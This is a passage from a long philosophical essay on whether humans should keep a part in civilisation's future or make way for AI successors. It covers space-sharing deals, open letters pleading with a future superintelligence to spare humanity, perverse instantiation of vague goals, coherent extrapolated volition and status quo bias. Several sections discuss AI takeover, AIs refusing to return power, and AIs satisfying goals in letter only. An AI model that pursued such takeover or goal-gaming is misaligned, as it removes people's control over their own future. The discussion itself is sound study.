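However, many choices lie between free and forced. Suppose AIs buy up land at the market price until most young couples can't afford a home big enough for children. The AIs have robbed nobody, but the couples have not freely chosen to remain childless. Or suppose a company designs artificial lovers to be so absorbing that their owners stop looking for human ones. People who think only force is objectionable have to accept both cases. Adding a right to the means of raising a family would deal with the first, and a right not to be manipulated might deal with the second. Even these rights would keep humanity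 going only as long as enough people wanted children.

### What nobody could undo

Replacing humanity would be permanent, so doubt about whether AIs would have any welfare is a reason to wait. Humans who stay can still step aside later. This argument from irreversibility appeals to anyone who wants the future to go well, even people who expect to favour the AIs in the end.

Doubts about ethics support the same conclusion, since conscious successors might still fill the universe with the wrong things. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. Suppose the most efficient way to increase total welfare is to create enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. Totalists would consider the result ideal, but critical-level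 theorists might consider it worse than nothing. The world that critical-level theorists consider ideal might contain about 1 per cent of the welfare that totalists think possible. A civilisation that acted on the wrong theory could therefore miss nearly all the value it could have created, without noticing.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes from this that humans should not be the ones deciding. People seldom consult moral philosophers, and seldom change their behaviour when an argument convinces them. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the right values, and that a world with no such guidance, like the present one, would have less than a tenth of that. On these guesses, leaving humans in charge permanently would waste more than 99 per cent of what the future could contain. These guesses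 depend on value continuing to grow with the number of happy minds, which philosophers dispute.

Even so, waiting has drawbacks. Nobody enjoys the better world in the meantime, and keeping AIs out of government now makes it less likely that they will ever be let in. Humans might also do something irreversible first, such as creating billions of digital minds and writing their servitude into law. In an earlier example, replacing humanity at once had an expected value of 2, while first finding out whether AIs were conscious had an expected value of 2.8. If each year of waiting also carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys everything of value, waiting is still better for up to about 336 years. If the chance is 1 per cent, waiting is better for only about 33 years. These figures favour replacement, because they assume that the AIs would face no such disasters.

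Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether human control is the more reversible option. Humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods, and it is unclear why leaving power with humans, who might pass it to AIs, should be safer than leaving it with AIs, who might pass it back. But the two cases are alike only if each side is equally able to make the other give up power, and humans probably could not force a superintelligence to keep a promise to return it. The essay therefore recommends that any early handover include a legal procedure, such as a constitutional convention, by which humans could take charge again. This procedure would work only if humanity were still alive, organised and competent enough to govern, so advocates of AI rule who take reversibility seriously have a reason to keep people practised at governing.

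The case for delay still gives humans no permanent claim to a place. Bentham's Bulldog argues that before a handover, AIs should show strong evidence of having no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, be willing to revise their values, have stable preferences, be much more intelligent than people, and have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. An AI could pass all of these tests without feeling anything, so they test whether AIs are fit to govern more than whether they are fit to replace people. If AIs passed them and were also clearly conscious and happy, uncertainty would no longer be much of a reason to keep humans.

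Some of the uncertainty may never go away, though. Philosophers have disagreed about the good life for more than two thousand years, so anyone who insisted on certainty about ethics would be refusing permanently while claiming only to delay. A fairer rule would be to wait for as long as we are likely to learn something that could change the decision. The argument then secures humanity's survival, and its final say on whether to make way, only during the wait.

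### Sharing out space

People who disagree about who should inherit the universe may not need to settle the question. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the solar system and perhaps much more, while reflective AIs use the rest of space for whatever is most valuable. Each side would give up what it minds losing least. Most people care mainly about what happens on and around Earth, and distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach. Those galaxies matter most to someone who wants as much value as possible, because they contain nearly all the resources.

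Both sides could gain a lot from the deal. Suppose people with ordinary values put 99 per cent of the importance on the nearby region, while impartial maximisers put 99.9 per cent on everywhere else. The deal gives the first group 99 per cent of what it wants and the second group 99.9 per cent. If they fought for everything with an even chance of winning, each would get 50 per cent on average, before counting the damage from the war.

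The deal costs an impartial maximiser surprisingly little. Suppose that humans get one unit of value from each unit of resources and AIs get *k* units. If AIs have everything, the total is *k*. If humans keep a share *s*, the total is

(1 − *s*)*k* + *s* = *k* − *s*(*k* − 1)

so the fraction lost is *s*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

| Share kept for humans (*s*) | Loss if *k* = 2 | Loss if *k* = 10 | Loss if *k* = 1,000 |
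|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0999% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.99% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.95% |

However efficient the AIs are, the loss can never be larger than the share. If about four billion galaxies are within reach, as in Nesov's essay, 0.1 per cent would be four million galaxies. The solar system would be a far smaller share, roughly one part in 4 × 10²⁰ if each galaxy has a hundred billion stars. So Shiller's point that resources are limited is a reason to give AIs most of them, but an extremely weak reason to leave humans with none.

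The formula assumes that humans do some good with their share. If they used it to run factory farms or torment digital minds, each unit might be worth −50 instead of 1. With *k* at 10 and *s* at 0.1 per cent, the loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the possibility of serious wrongdoing in the human region in exchange for better values everywhere else. The victims would hardly agree to this, and there could be a great many of them across four million galaxies. The essay already assumes that ordinary people would object if AIs built giant torture chambers in distant space, so it would only be fair to forbid torture in the human region too.

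How much the AIs would give up by leaving humans a region also depends on how soon they want their own share. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so for the first few years or decades the human region would include almost everything an impatient AI might want. A patient AI could take a small amount of material and leave for other stars, but an impatient one might see the Sun as fuel for its computers. A commenter on the piece replies that under any vaguely democratic system with some respect for human rights, many people would choose to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. They would need the Sun where it is.

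It would be harder to agree on what "most valuable" means in the distant region. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find any objective moral truths and act on them. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act like a parliament of the moral views that people would hold after careful reflection. For example, totalists might have half the seats, critical-level theorists 20 per cent, and people who see no reason to create extra happy lives the remaining 30 per cent. But people might regret having signed if the best use of space turned out to be vast numbers of lives barely worth living, which Bentham's Bulldog concedes would horrify most of them.

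Their descendants might regret it even more. If the human population grew by 1 per cent a year, 8 billion people would become about 168 trillion after a thousand years. People crowded into the human region could fairly ask why their ancestors had signed away everything beyond it. Regular reviews of the boundary would help, but by then the AIs would be strong enough to refuse any change or ignore the boundary altogether.

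Under the deal, humans would really govern their own region but have almost no say anywhere else. That is much more power than the people of Banks's Culture have, but it falls short of the full pro-human aim because nearly all of civilisation would go on without humans. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a note that treats confining humanity to a "terrarium" as a tragedy on a cosmic scale. The note assumes that the rest of the universe has gone to waste, whereas under the deal it would be full of good lives. A pro-human negotiator could still ask that people be free to leave the human region, settle among the AIs and vote there. This would take very few resources from the AIs, unless the settlers' votes changed how the AIs used the rest.

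### Letters to a future superintelligence

A few writers have addressed their case for humanity to the AIs that might one day threaten it. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, offered practical reasons for not exterminating people. On 18 March 2023, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) published an open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong. They begin by asking the AI to spare humanity, and mostly assume that it neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms for something else. They hope the letter will end up in the text that companies use to train future AIs. One commenter thought it would be too late to persuade a finished superintelligence, but that such writing had a small chance of influencing what an AI became during training.

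The letter repeats the argument from irreversibility in terms of the AI's own interests. An AI about to turn whole planets into computers will soon know much more than it does now, and may discover some use for humans. It might be able to recreate them later, but this could take more resources than keeping them. A commenter answered in the voice of a hostile AI that it would eventually work out the best strategy, so humans should not expect its "current uncertainty" to save them for long. This seems right for an AI with fixed goals and no interest in ethics, because it benefits from keeping its options open only until it knows which one best serves its goals.

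Miller and colleagues also suggest that the AI might be under observation. Its makers might have hidden a trap in its code, or aliens might be watching to see how it treats weaker creatures. It might be in a simulation designed to test whether it can be trusted. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which defends this approach, traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

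If sparing humanity takes few resources, the argument needs only a small probability that the AI is in a test, as *Alignment by default* also emphasises. Suppose that an AI scores 1 if it gets everything it wants and 0 if the designers of a test shut it down. Sparing humans uses a fraction *c* of its resources, which leaves it with a score of 1 − *c*. If it destroys humanity, and the probability that it is in a test is *q*, its expected score is 1 − *q*. It therefore does better to spare humans whenever *q* is greater than *c*.

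Yudkowsky has estimated the cost of leaving Earth its sunlight. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a hole for Earth. The hole would cost about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a chance of one in two billion that the AI was in a test would be enough. (A hole that moves with Earth is the cheapest design. A fixed gap around Earth's whole orbit would cost about one part in 23,000.)

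But the calculation assumes that the designers of the test would want the AI to spare humans. They might be studying something else, or might even reward an AI for getting rid of humans. If the probability of such a reward is *r*, the AI should spare humans only if *q* − *r* is greater than about *c*. A human-built AI has some reason to think that humans or their heirs would be running the test, so *q* is likely to be larger than *r*. Still, a superintelligence might be able to tell that it was not in a test, and then the argument would give it no reason to spare humans. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, rejects the related hope that an AI indifferent to people would leave them a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

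The letter's plainest argument is that keeping humans alive would take very few resources. A living person's body uses only about 100 watts, so an AI that wanted to keep 8 billion people alive could do it on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire who won't part with a few dollars applies here too, because an AI that didn't want to keep humans alive would have no reason to use even that much power on them.

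The prospect of trade wouldn't necessarily make an AI want to keep humans around. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In MIRI's example, Freedonia can make both hot dogs and buns in fewer hours than Sylvania. If Freedonia specialises in buns, its working time for the same meals falls from 26 hours to 25, while Sylvania's falls from 50 to 45. But the principle assumes that both countries will go on existing. When cars arrived, owners sent many horses to slaughter because the horses' work was worth less than their feed. An AI might likewise gain more by taking Earth's sunlight for its own use than by buying anything humans could sell it.

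Another letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, suggests that humans might notice things the AI had missed. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that an AI that wanted fresh perspectives could design minds that were more varied than ours and used less energy. Humans would then have little to offer an AI that valued them only for their usefulness.

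If keeping humans alive takes few resources, an AI that cares about them only slightly can still act on that preference. However, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that the AI would have to care in the right way. People who love nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that was fond of humans might likewise want to change them. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or govern people for ever by the values of the 2020s. It might care about all living things equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. These examples are not forecasts, but they show why an AI's slight fondness for humans might not do them much good. One reader of the 2023 letter worried that its arguments could persuade an AI to keep people alive in lives not worth living.

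The requests in the letters are also very modest. In an updated version, Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral researcher at Goldsmiths in London, asks AIs not to "Replace" humans. His definition covers killing or enslaving people, making them suffer much more than they do now, and ruining the ecosystems they need. It deliberately excludes taking control of the accessible universe, so long as the AI avoids those harms. He also asks AIs to consult a fairly large number of thoughtful people and to put off any replacement, perhaps for hundreds of years. An AI could agree to all of this and still make every important decision itself. Humans would survive and live about as well as they do today, though possibly only until the delay ended.

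Miller (2023), in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, tentatively puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40 per cent. He thinks our best hope is that even AIs indifferent to people will see some practical benefit in sparing us and sharing a small part of the universe. If his estimate is right, these appeals are worth making, but it would be unwise to build a superintelligence that we would have to persuade.

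## The objection that the goal is too vague

Even a superintelligence that did whatever people asked would need to know what they were asking for. "Keep humans as significant participants in the future" sounds like a clear request, but it leaves five things open:

- which humans, since uploads and gene-edited descendants may or may not count
- how many, since three hundred villagers are as human as three hundred billion people
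- for how long, whether a century or until the stars go out
- at what cost to other minds, if they could make better use of the same resources
- who judges whether the part that humans play is still significant

Someone who calls the goal too vague may be making any of three complaints:

1. The words are ambiguous, so people who repeat them may mean different things.
2. People who agree on the words still want different futures.
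3. Nobody could safely give the goal to a powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches a vast range of possible actions for whichever best achieves its goal.

Defining the terms would remove the ambiguity, and a vote or a negotiation might settle the disagreement, but neither step would make the instruction safe to give to a machine.

### Unclear words and clear disagreements

Even "human extinction" has several meanings, as an essay in Salon (2023) points out. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Most people have terminal extinction in mind, but according to the essay some technological futurists use the phrase differently. A company could therefore keep a promise to prevent final extinction even if humans died out, as long as AIs succeeded them.

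"Participant" is just as vague, because it can cover any of the five levels from bare survival to the final say. But a speaker can fix this in a sentence or two, for example by saying that "taking part" means sharing in decisions about the future as a whole, and that "humans" means people now alive, their descendants, and uploads of either. Others may dislike these definitions, but they will understand the speaker's goal.

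They may also accept her definition but want different things. Suppose a farmer in Kenya and an engineer in California both agree that humans should share in decisions about the whole. The farmer wants billions of people to stay on Earth and to have a veto over anything that affects its climate. The engineer wants a few million people to settle the galaxy alongside AIs, and would give up the veto if it made the AIs miserable. They understand each other but want very different futures. People who all believe in fair taxes disagree in the same way, and few would conclude that fair taxation is a meaningless goal.

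### A request that a machine could grant badly

Suppose somebody tells a superintelligence to keep humans involved in running the world. The AI keeps ten thousand people in a pleasant valley, and has edited their genes to make them cheerful, sociable and not very curious. Every Sunday they all vote on minor matters, such as the colour of the lamp posts and which song to sing at the harvest festival, and the AI carries out each decision exactly. It controls the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

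The AI need not be malicious. If it measures success by turnout and voter satisfaction, the valley scores better than any real democracy. If it has other uses for its resources, the valley also uses few of them. Bostrom calls this kind of result perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the words of a goal but defeats its purpose. Häggström (2014), discussing Bostrom's book, says it seems hard or even impossible to write an explicit list of values that rules out such results.

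The obvious remedy is to add a clause, but an AI could satisfy each new clause in letter only.

| Clause added | How an AI could satisfy it in letter only |
|---|---|
| The votes must concern important matters | It holds votes on war and peace, but arranges things so that every option leads to the same result |
| The votes must change what happens | It offers a choice between two plans that suit it equally well |
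| Nobody may edit the voters | It leaves their genes alone and shapes their opinions through schools and entertainment |
| The AI may not influence the voters' opinions | It tells them nothing, so they vote without understanding the question |
| There must be at least eight billion humans | It keeps exactly eight billion, however many children people want |
| The arrangement must last for ever | It preserves today's institutions long after people have outgrown them |
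| Humans must say that they are content with their share | It brings up children who have never heard of a larger one |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a similar problem with the phrase "free people getting what they want". An AI could keep people apart to stop them hurting each other, or let humanity grow and change while nudging it towards the AI's own odd tastes. Or it could put everyone's mind into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the controls would become dictator permanently. Even an AI that cared about everything people value except novelty might repeat the same excellent day for ever.

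In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives a general reason why such lists fail. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers gave an AI only the ten that seemed most important, it could sacrifice all the others. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from danger and distress but disregard their liberty.

Other views face the same problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses happiness as his main example of a goal that a programmer might try to write down, and adds that justice, freedom and democracy would raise similar problems.

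A current chatbot could probably tell that nobody had the valley in mind. The best repair may therefore be to stop adding clauses and tell the AI to do what we mean. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that this could work in principle, since the builders would not have to list every human value. But they would have to make the AI want to do what people mean, which the book says is far beyond current methods and which is harder than making it understand them. This repair also assumes that we mean something definite.

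### What ants should ask of humans

A far superior mind would have options that no human has ever thought of, and our instructions might have no definite meaning when applied to them. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer uses an analogy. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and looks for a sensible request they could have made. He assumes that the humans obey and aim at what the ants want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a kind human would think best for them.

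The chapter consists largely of seven very short memoirs by ant-serving humans. In the first, they build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so they are helpless when a disease strikes the colonies. In the second, they have more freedom and enjoy killing any anteater that threatens a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals beside the colonies so that they can kill them. The ants can't understand what an anteater farm is.

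Stricter rules would prevent the farms, but each of them would also keep humans from stopping a deadly fungus. If humans may study the world in their spare time but help only in the old ways, they can identify the fungus but must let it spread. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead sick ants away from the colony but can't make an antifungal.

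In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist, though they might have liked to live on some of them, even in slightly different hills. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It concludes that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a journey would no longer be much like ants.

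His story raises a more serious problem for the pro-human view than for more modest goals. Ants could in some sense want to live safely in undisturbed hills, and they get that in the sixth memoir. But they could not share in a decision about Mars, because that requires some idea of what the decision is about. If superintelligences are as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, humans might survive in comfort and still be unable to take part in anything that mattered.

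The comparison with humans and ants may not hold. Conitzer points out that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI, and that he has deliberately left out brain implants and other enhancements. A superintelligence might be only somewhat better than the best human experts, so people could follow its reasoning with effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident of this, since quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what we can grasp. An AI might also know everything about brains without knowing what it is like to be a person, and then humans could tell it something it could not find out for itself.

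People, presumably unlike ants, can also think about their own ignorance. A patient who knows no chemistry can ask what a drug will do to her and refuse to take it. Humans could similarly ask an AI not to do anything they would refuse if they understood it. There is probably a fact about what a woman would think of a proposal after studying it for ten years, because she would still be herself, whereas an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. The analogy with ants is therefore a good warning about decisions we could never understand, however long we studied them, but a weaker one about decisions that are merely difficult. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's decisions would be of each kind.

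### Vague goals and firm minimums

A goal with many borderline cases can still rule out a great deal. Nobody has an exact definition of health, and doctors can disagree about whether a man of ninety who can't run is healthy, but they all agree that a man with cholera is not. People also argue about whether seat-belt laws reduce liberty, but everyone knows that slavery does. In the same way, people who can't say exactly how large a part humans should play can still say that the valley is too small.

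This is a good reply for people who pursue the goal themselves. It is less reassuring about machines, because vague words work in human institutions partly through constant correction. A court can apply a rule about "reasonable care" to a case the rule's drafters never imagined, and parliament can change the rule if the court gets it wrong. If an AI reshaped the world permanently, no one could later correct how it had interpreted the goal.

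A more promising reply is to set minimum requirements, much as building codes require fire exits without defining what makes a house beautiful. Charbel Raphael has sketched six such principles for organisations that build superintelligence, including avoiding irreversible lock-in, distributing power, keeping systems correctable and protecting people's ability to reflect. Someone could agree to all six without picturing an ideal future.

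Yudkowsky's paper contains a rule that would favour floors, on which an AI guided by people's predicted future wishes should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that our very distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, but quite a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the same paper he demotes the rule to something that humanity might adopt afterwards, because a built-in bias towards caution could be very hard to remove.)

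If the goal sets a floor, an optimiser with other aims will give people only the minimum. A landlord who must by law heat his flats to 18 degrees will often heat them to exactly 18. The principles can also be gamed in the same way as the clauses in the table, since an AI could "distribute power" by giving ten thousand people equal but negligible shares. Correctability is the exception, because people who really can stop the AI and reword its instructions can fix the other clauses if they get them wrong at first. But this works only while they can still notice the mistake, and the contented voters in the valley no longer can.

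### Leaving the answer to a procedure

People could agree on a fair way to find a good future instead of defining one. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligence do this search based on what people would want if they had learned and reflected more.

He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. The AI would help humanity with its larger wishes as a helpful friend would help Fred, by predicting how those wishes would change as people learned more and grew wiser. It would act only where the predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. Where they diverged or were unpredictable, it would leave the options open, and if they were too chaotic to predict at all, it would shut down safely. Arbital's *Coherent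 extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, says the AI should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want it to, but should let them choose their own pizza toppings.

On this plan, nobody has to define "significant participant" in advance, because the AI would hand back whatever decisions people would still want to make. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid but not to do humanity's work for it, and he expected direct votes to take over as people became wise enough to handle them.

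The procedure also has a political purpose. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to run an experiment, and people who want different futures might likewise agree on a method before they know what result it will give. But they would first have to agree on whose wishes to count. Arbital defends counting everyone now alive and giving each person equal weight. One commenter replied that others could as easily propose counting everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. Moret objects that the proposal consults only humans, although animals and digital minds would have to live with the result, and wants to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings. Arbital answers that if we ought to include animals, our improved wishes will be for the AI to include them, but this would not protect animals if our wishes turned out otherwise.

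Even fair-looking rules for combining wishes can go badly wrong. Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Ninety-nine per cent would create a world worth 1 to everybody else. The other 1 per cent are sadists who would create a hell worth −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each decent person. An empty universe is worth 0, which is slightly better, so the majority would do well to let the sadists have all the resources in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky added this problem to the Arbital page in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, and wrote that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal. The page also warns that the whole scheme is far too difficult for a first superintelligent AI.

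A looser procedure is to keep many ways of life open and let people choose among them over time. Samuel's pluralism points in this direction. The procedure would aim at what Forethought calls a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. People can work towards such a state without knowing the final goal, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help. This requires much less foresight than extrapolating the wishes of all humanity. It also gives humans a part for as long as the choosing continues, provided that they and not only the AIs do it.

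### A procedure that chooses replacement

An open procedure might end by recommending that humanity make way for something better. Shiller reached that conclusion through careful reflection, from premises that many people find plausible, so a wiser humanity could reach it too. In a footnote, Conitzer similarly supposes that the right thing for a superintelligence to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard, and he wonders whether we would be willing to let that happen.

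Yudkowsky chooses not to write a bill of rights into the system to prevent bad results, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thinks any greatly improved future would contain something that horrifies us, much as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge would have to decide whether her horror at human extinction was wisdom or the same kind of prejudice.

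Arbital adds a more elaborate check in case most people turn out to be selfish at heart. If the first result went against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. This might exclude would-be tyrants but would not exclude people like Shiller, who wants humanity to make way for AI out of generosity.

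The pro-human reply should start from the difference between making a choice and having it predicted. If living people discussed replacement for centuries and each freely decided to have no children, humans would have taken part in the decision, even if the result was sad. If an AI calculated that wiser versions of those people would have agreed, and acted on that, they would have taken no part. A husband who correctly predicts that his wife would agree to sell the house should still ask her. So a pro-human person can let a procedure recommend anything, as long as actual people have to confirm whatever can't be undone. This requirement is not neutral, and Yudkowsky might well regard it as one more right that a programmer had no business building in, but we can hardly expect someone who thinks human participation matters to leave it out.

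It would not make the procedure safe to automate, because an AI that wanted a confirmation could produce people who would give it. Definitions can remove the ambiguity and politics can deal with much of the disagreement, but the complaint about optimisers still holds. It applies to successionists too, since an AI told to create worthy successors could fill the galaxy with machines that passed every written test of worthiness and felt nothing. This is a strong reason not to hand any goal for the whole future to a machine that nobody can correct, but it doesn't give people a reason to abandon the goal themselves, just as parents who can't define a happy childhood needn't stop trying to give their children one.

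## The objection that the goal favours the status quo

Humans run civilisation today, so people who want them to keep a part in it may only be attached to the way things are, even if they can say exactly what they want. This is a charge of status quo bias, which means preferring a state of affairs only because it is the present one. It differs from the charge of speciesism because people can have this bias towards anything, such as a tax code.

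### How firmly people hold on to what they have

Bostrom and Ord (2006) review several experiments on status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*. In one, students were given either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate for filling in a questionnaire, and could then swap. The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have preferred the other gift, but about 90 per cent kept the one they had.

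In another experiment, researchers asked people to imagine investing a large inheritance in one of two companies, in treasury bills or in municipal bonds. Each option became much more popular when the researchers said that a good part of the money was already in it, although moving the money would have cost almost nothing.

Two groups of electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In that group, 60.2 per cent chose the service they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's more reliable service. It is hard to believe that the two groups happened to have opposite tastes.

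Part of the explanation is probably that people give more weight to losses than to gains. In a well-known experiment, people were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Everyone can picture what would be lost if humanity ended, such as children in playgrounds, while the gains would go to beings nobody has met. We should therefore expect people to reject replacement more firmly than the arguments justify, even if they are right to reject it.

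Bostrom and Ord admit that bias is hard to prove. The students may have quickly grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational. Bostrom and Ord use "bias" only for a mistake of judgement, in which someone wrongly thinks an option is better because it is the present one.

### The reversal test

To detect this mistake, Bostrom and Ord propose a test. They were writing about raising human intelligence by safe genetic engineering, but the test works for any quantity that can go up or down:

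1. Someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that would be worse too, she has to explain why the quantity can't be improved from where it is.
4. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is like that of a walker lost in foggy hills. She could be on a summit, but slopes are far more common than summits, so a step in one direction or the other will probably take her uphill.

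Bostrom and Ord cite the US President's Council on Bioethics as an example. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not want shorter ones either. American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century, and the council never explained why it should stop there. Opposition to making everybody four inches taller is much easier to defend, because doors, clothes and cars fit people as they are and nobody would gain much from being taller.

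### Trying the test on humanity

Humans already make nearly all decisions about civilisation, so their share can hardly rise. Someone who thinks a smaller share would be worse may believe that a larger share is always better, without believing that the present share happens to be ideal. Similarly, nobody accuses a health minister of status quo bias for wanting to keep a country's infant survival rate at 99.9 per cent. This doesn't prove that more human control is always better, but it means the simple test can't show that preferring it is a bias.

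The pro-human view also doesn't require humanity to keep its present share. Someone who would accept a fall from nearly 100 per cent to 10, but not to zero, is recommending a very large change. She still has to explain why the best share lies in between, and she can do so by pointing out that humans and AIs would both have to live with the results. People who insist on humanity's present near-monopoly are more open to the suspicion that they favour the status quo.

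An objector could instead measure how much people delegate to machines, which can rise or fall. Machines already help to land planes, filter spam and assess loan applications. Someone who wants machines to read more X-rays and no longer control weapons passes the test, but someone who thinks every present boundary is in the right place almost certainly fails it.

Human numbers can also go up or down. There were about one billion people in 1800 and there are more than eight billion now, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's number were the best. A defender can say that governments would have to treat people badly to change the number quickly. That doesn't show the number is ideal, but her view doesn't require it to be. Bostrom and Ord note that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.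 The best number of humans is therefore unlikely to be 8.3 billion, but it could easily be more than zero.

A pro-human person should concede that humans would benefit from being cleverer. There is little case for keeping average cognitive ability, the quantity that Bostrom and Ord had in mind, at its present level. A defender of that level might argue that evolution has already found the best one, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But a trait that suited past conditions may not suit present ones. A taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now that sugar is plentiful. Similarly, large brains once needed more food than people could easily find, and large heads made birth more dangerous.

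A defender of the human-centred view need not accept that cleverer beings should replace humans. A headteacher can raise the average mark at her school by teaching the pupils better, or by expelling them and admitting cleverer children from elsewhere. Both methods raise the average, but only the first helps the pupils. Most people would refuse to replace humanity with either cleverer or duller beings, which looks like a failure of the reversal test. But they can explain their refusal without claiming that our present intelligence is ideal, because they object to the replacement itself.

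Our descendants could resemble us more closely than they do now, if everyone had clones instead of children, or much less closely. Many people would dislike both. They can defend this by saying that mixing two parents' genes produces useful variety, and that parents need to understand a child well enough to bring it up. These are good reasons to want some resemblance but not too much, though they don't show that the present degree is best. Someone who would refuse a useful new sense as firmly as she would refuse to give up her hearing is probably biased towards the status quo.

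Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modification, that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they think, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. The test is restricted when the quantity in question is already at its limit or the change is very large, and both restrictions affect the questions that matter most to the pro-human view. The test most weakens the case for smaller attachments, such as a wish to keep human bodies exactly as they are.

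### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, is for people who answer the first by pointing to the drawbacks or risks of change. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to compensate. People should surely take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. But if it is good to end up cleverer in this way, it would also have been good to take the therapy if the water had never been contaminated.

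The example works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if people do nothing. At first, someone who favours the status quo wants the therapy because it keeps intelligence at its present level. Later, she can keep that level only by poisoning the water, and hardly anyone would do that. By then she has already considered the risks and drawbacks of being cleverer.

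A similar story can test attitudes to AI. Suppose an infection makes people worse at judging public questions, and governments hand half their decisions to AIs to keep government as good as it was. Decades later the infection dies out. If the AIs keep making those decisions, people will have the best government in history. Would it be absurd to take them back?

It would probably be absurd to take back air traffic control, since passengers care about arriving and hardly at all about who directs the planes. By the logic of the test, people should then welcome AI controllers of that quality without waiting for an infection. But it would not be absurd to take back criminal sentencing, or the decision whether to settle another planet. A man who lets his sister run his affairs while he is ill may want them back when he recovers, even if she is better at it. The cases differ because people value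 making some of their own decisions, whereas nobody values brain damage for its own sake. The test therefore helps identify which decisions people guard only from habit, but it doesn't show that they should hand over all their decisions.

### What our ancestors would have said

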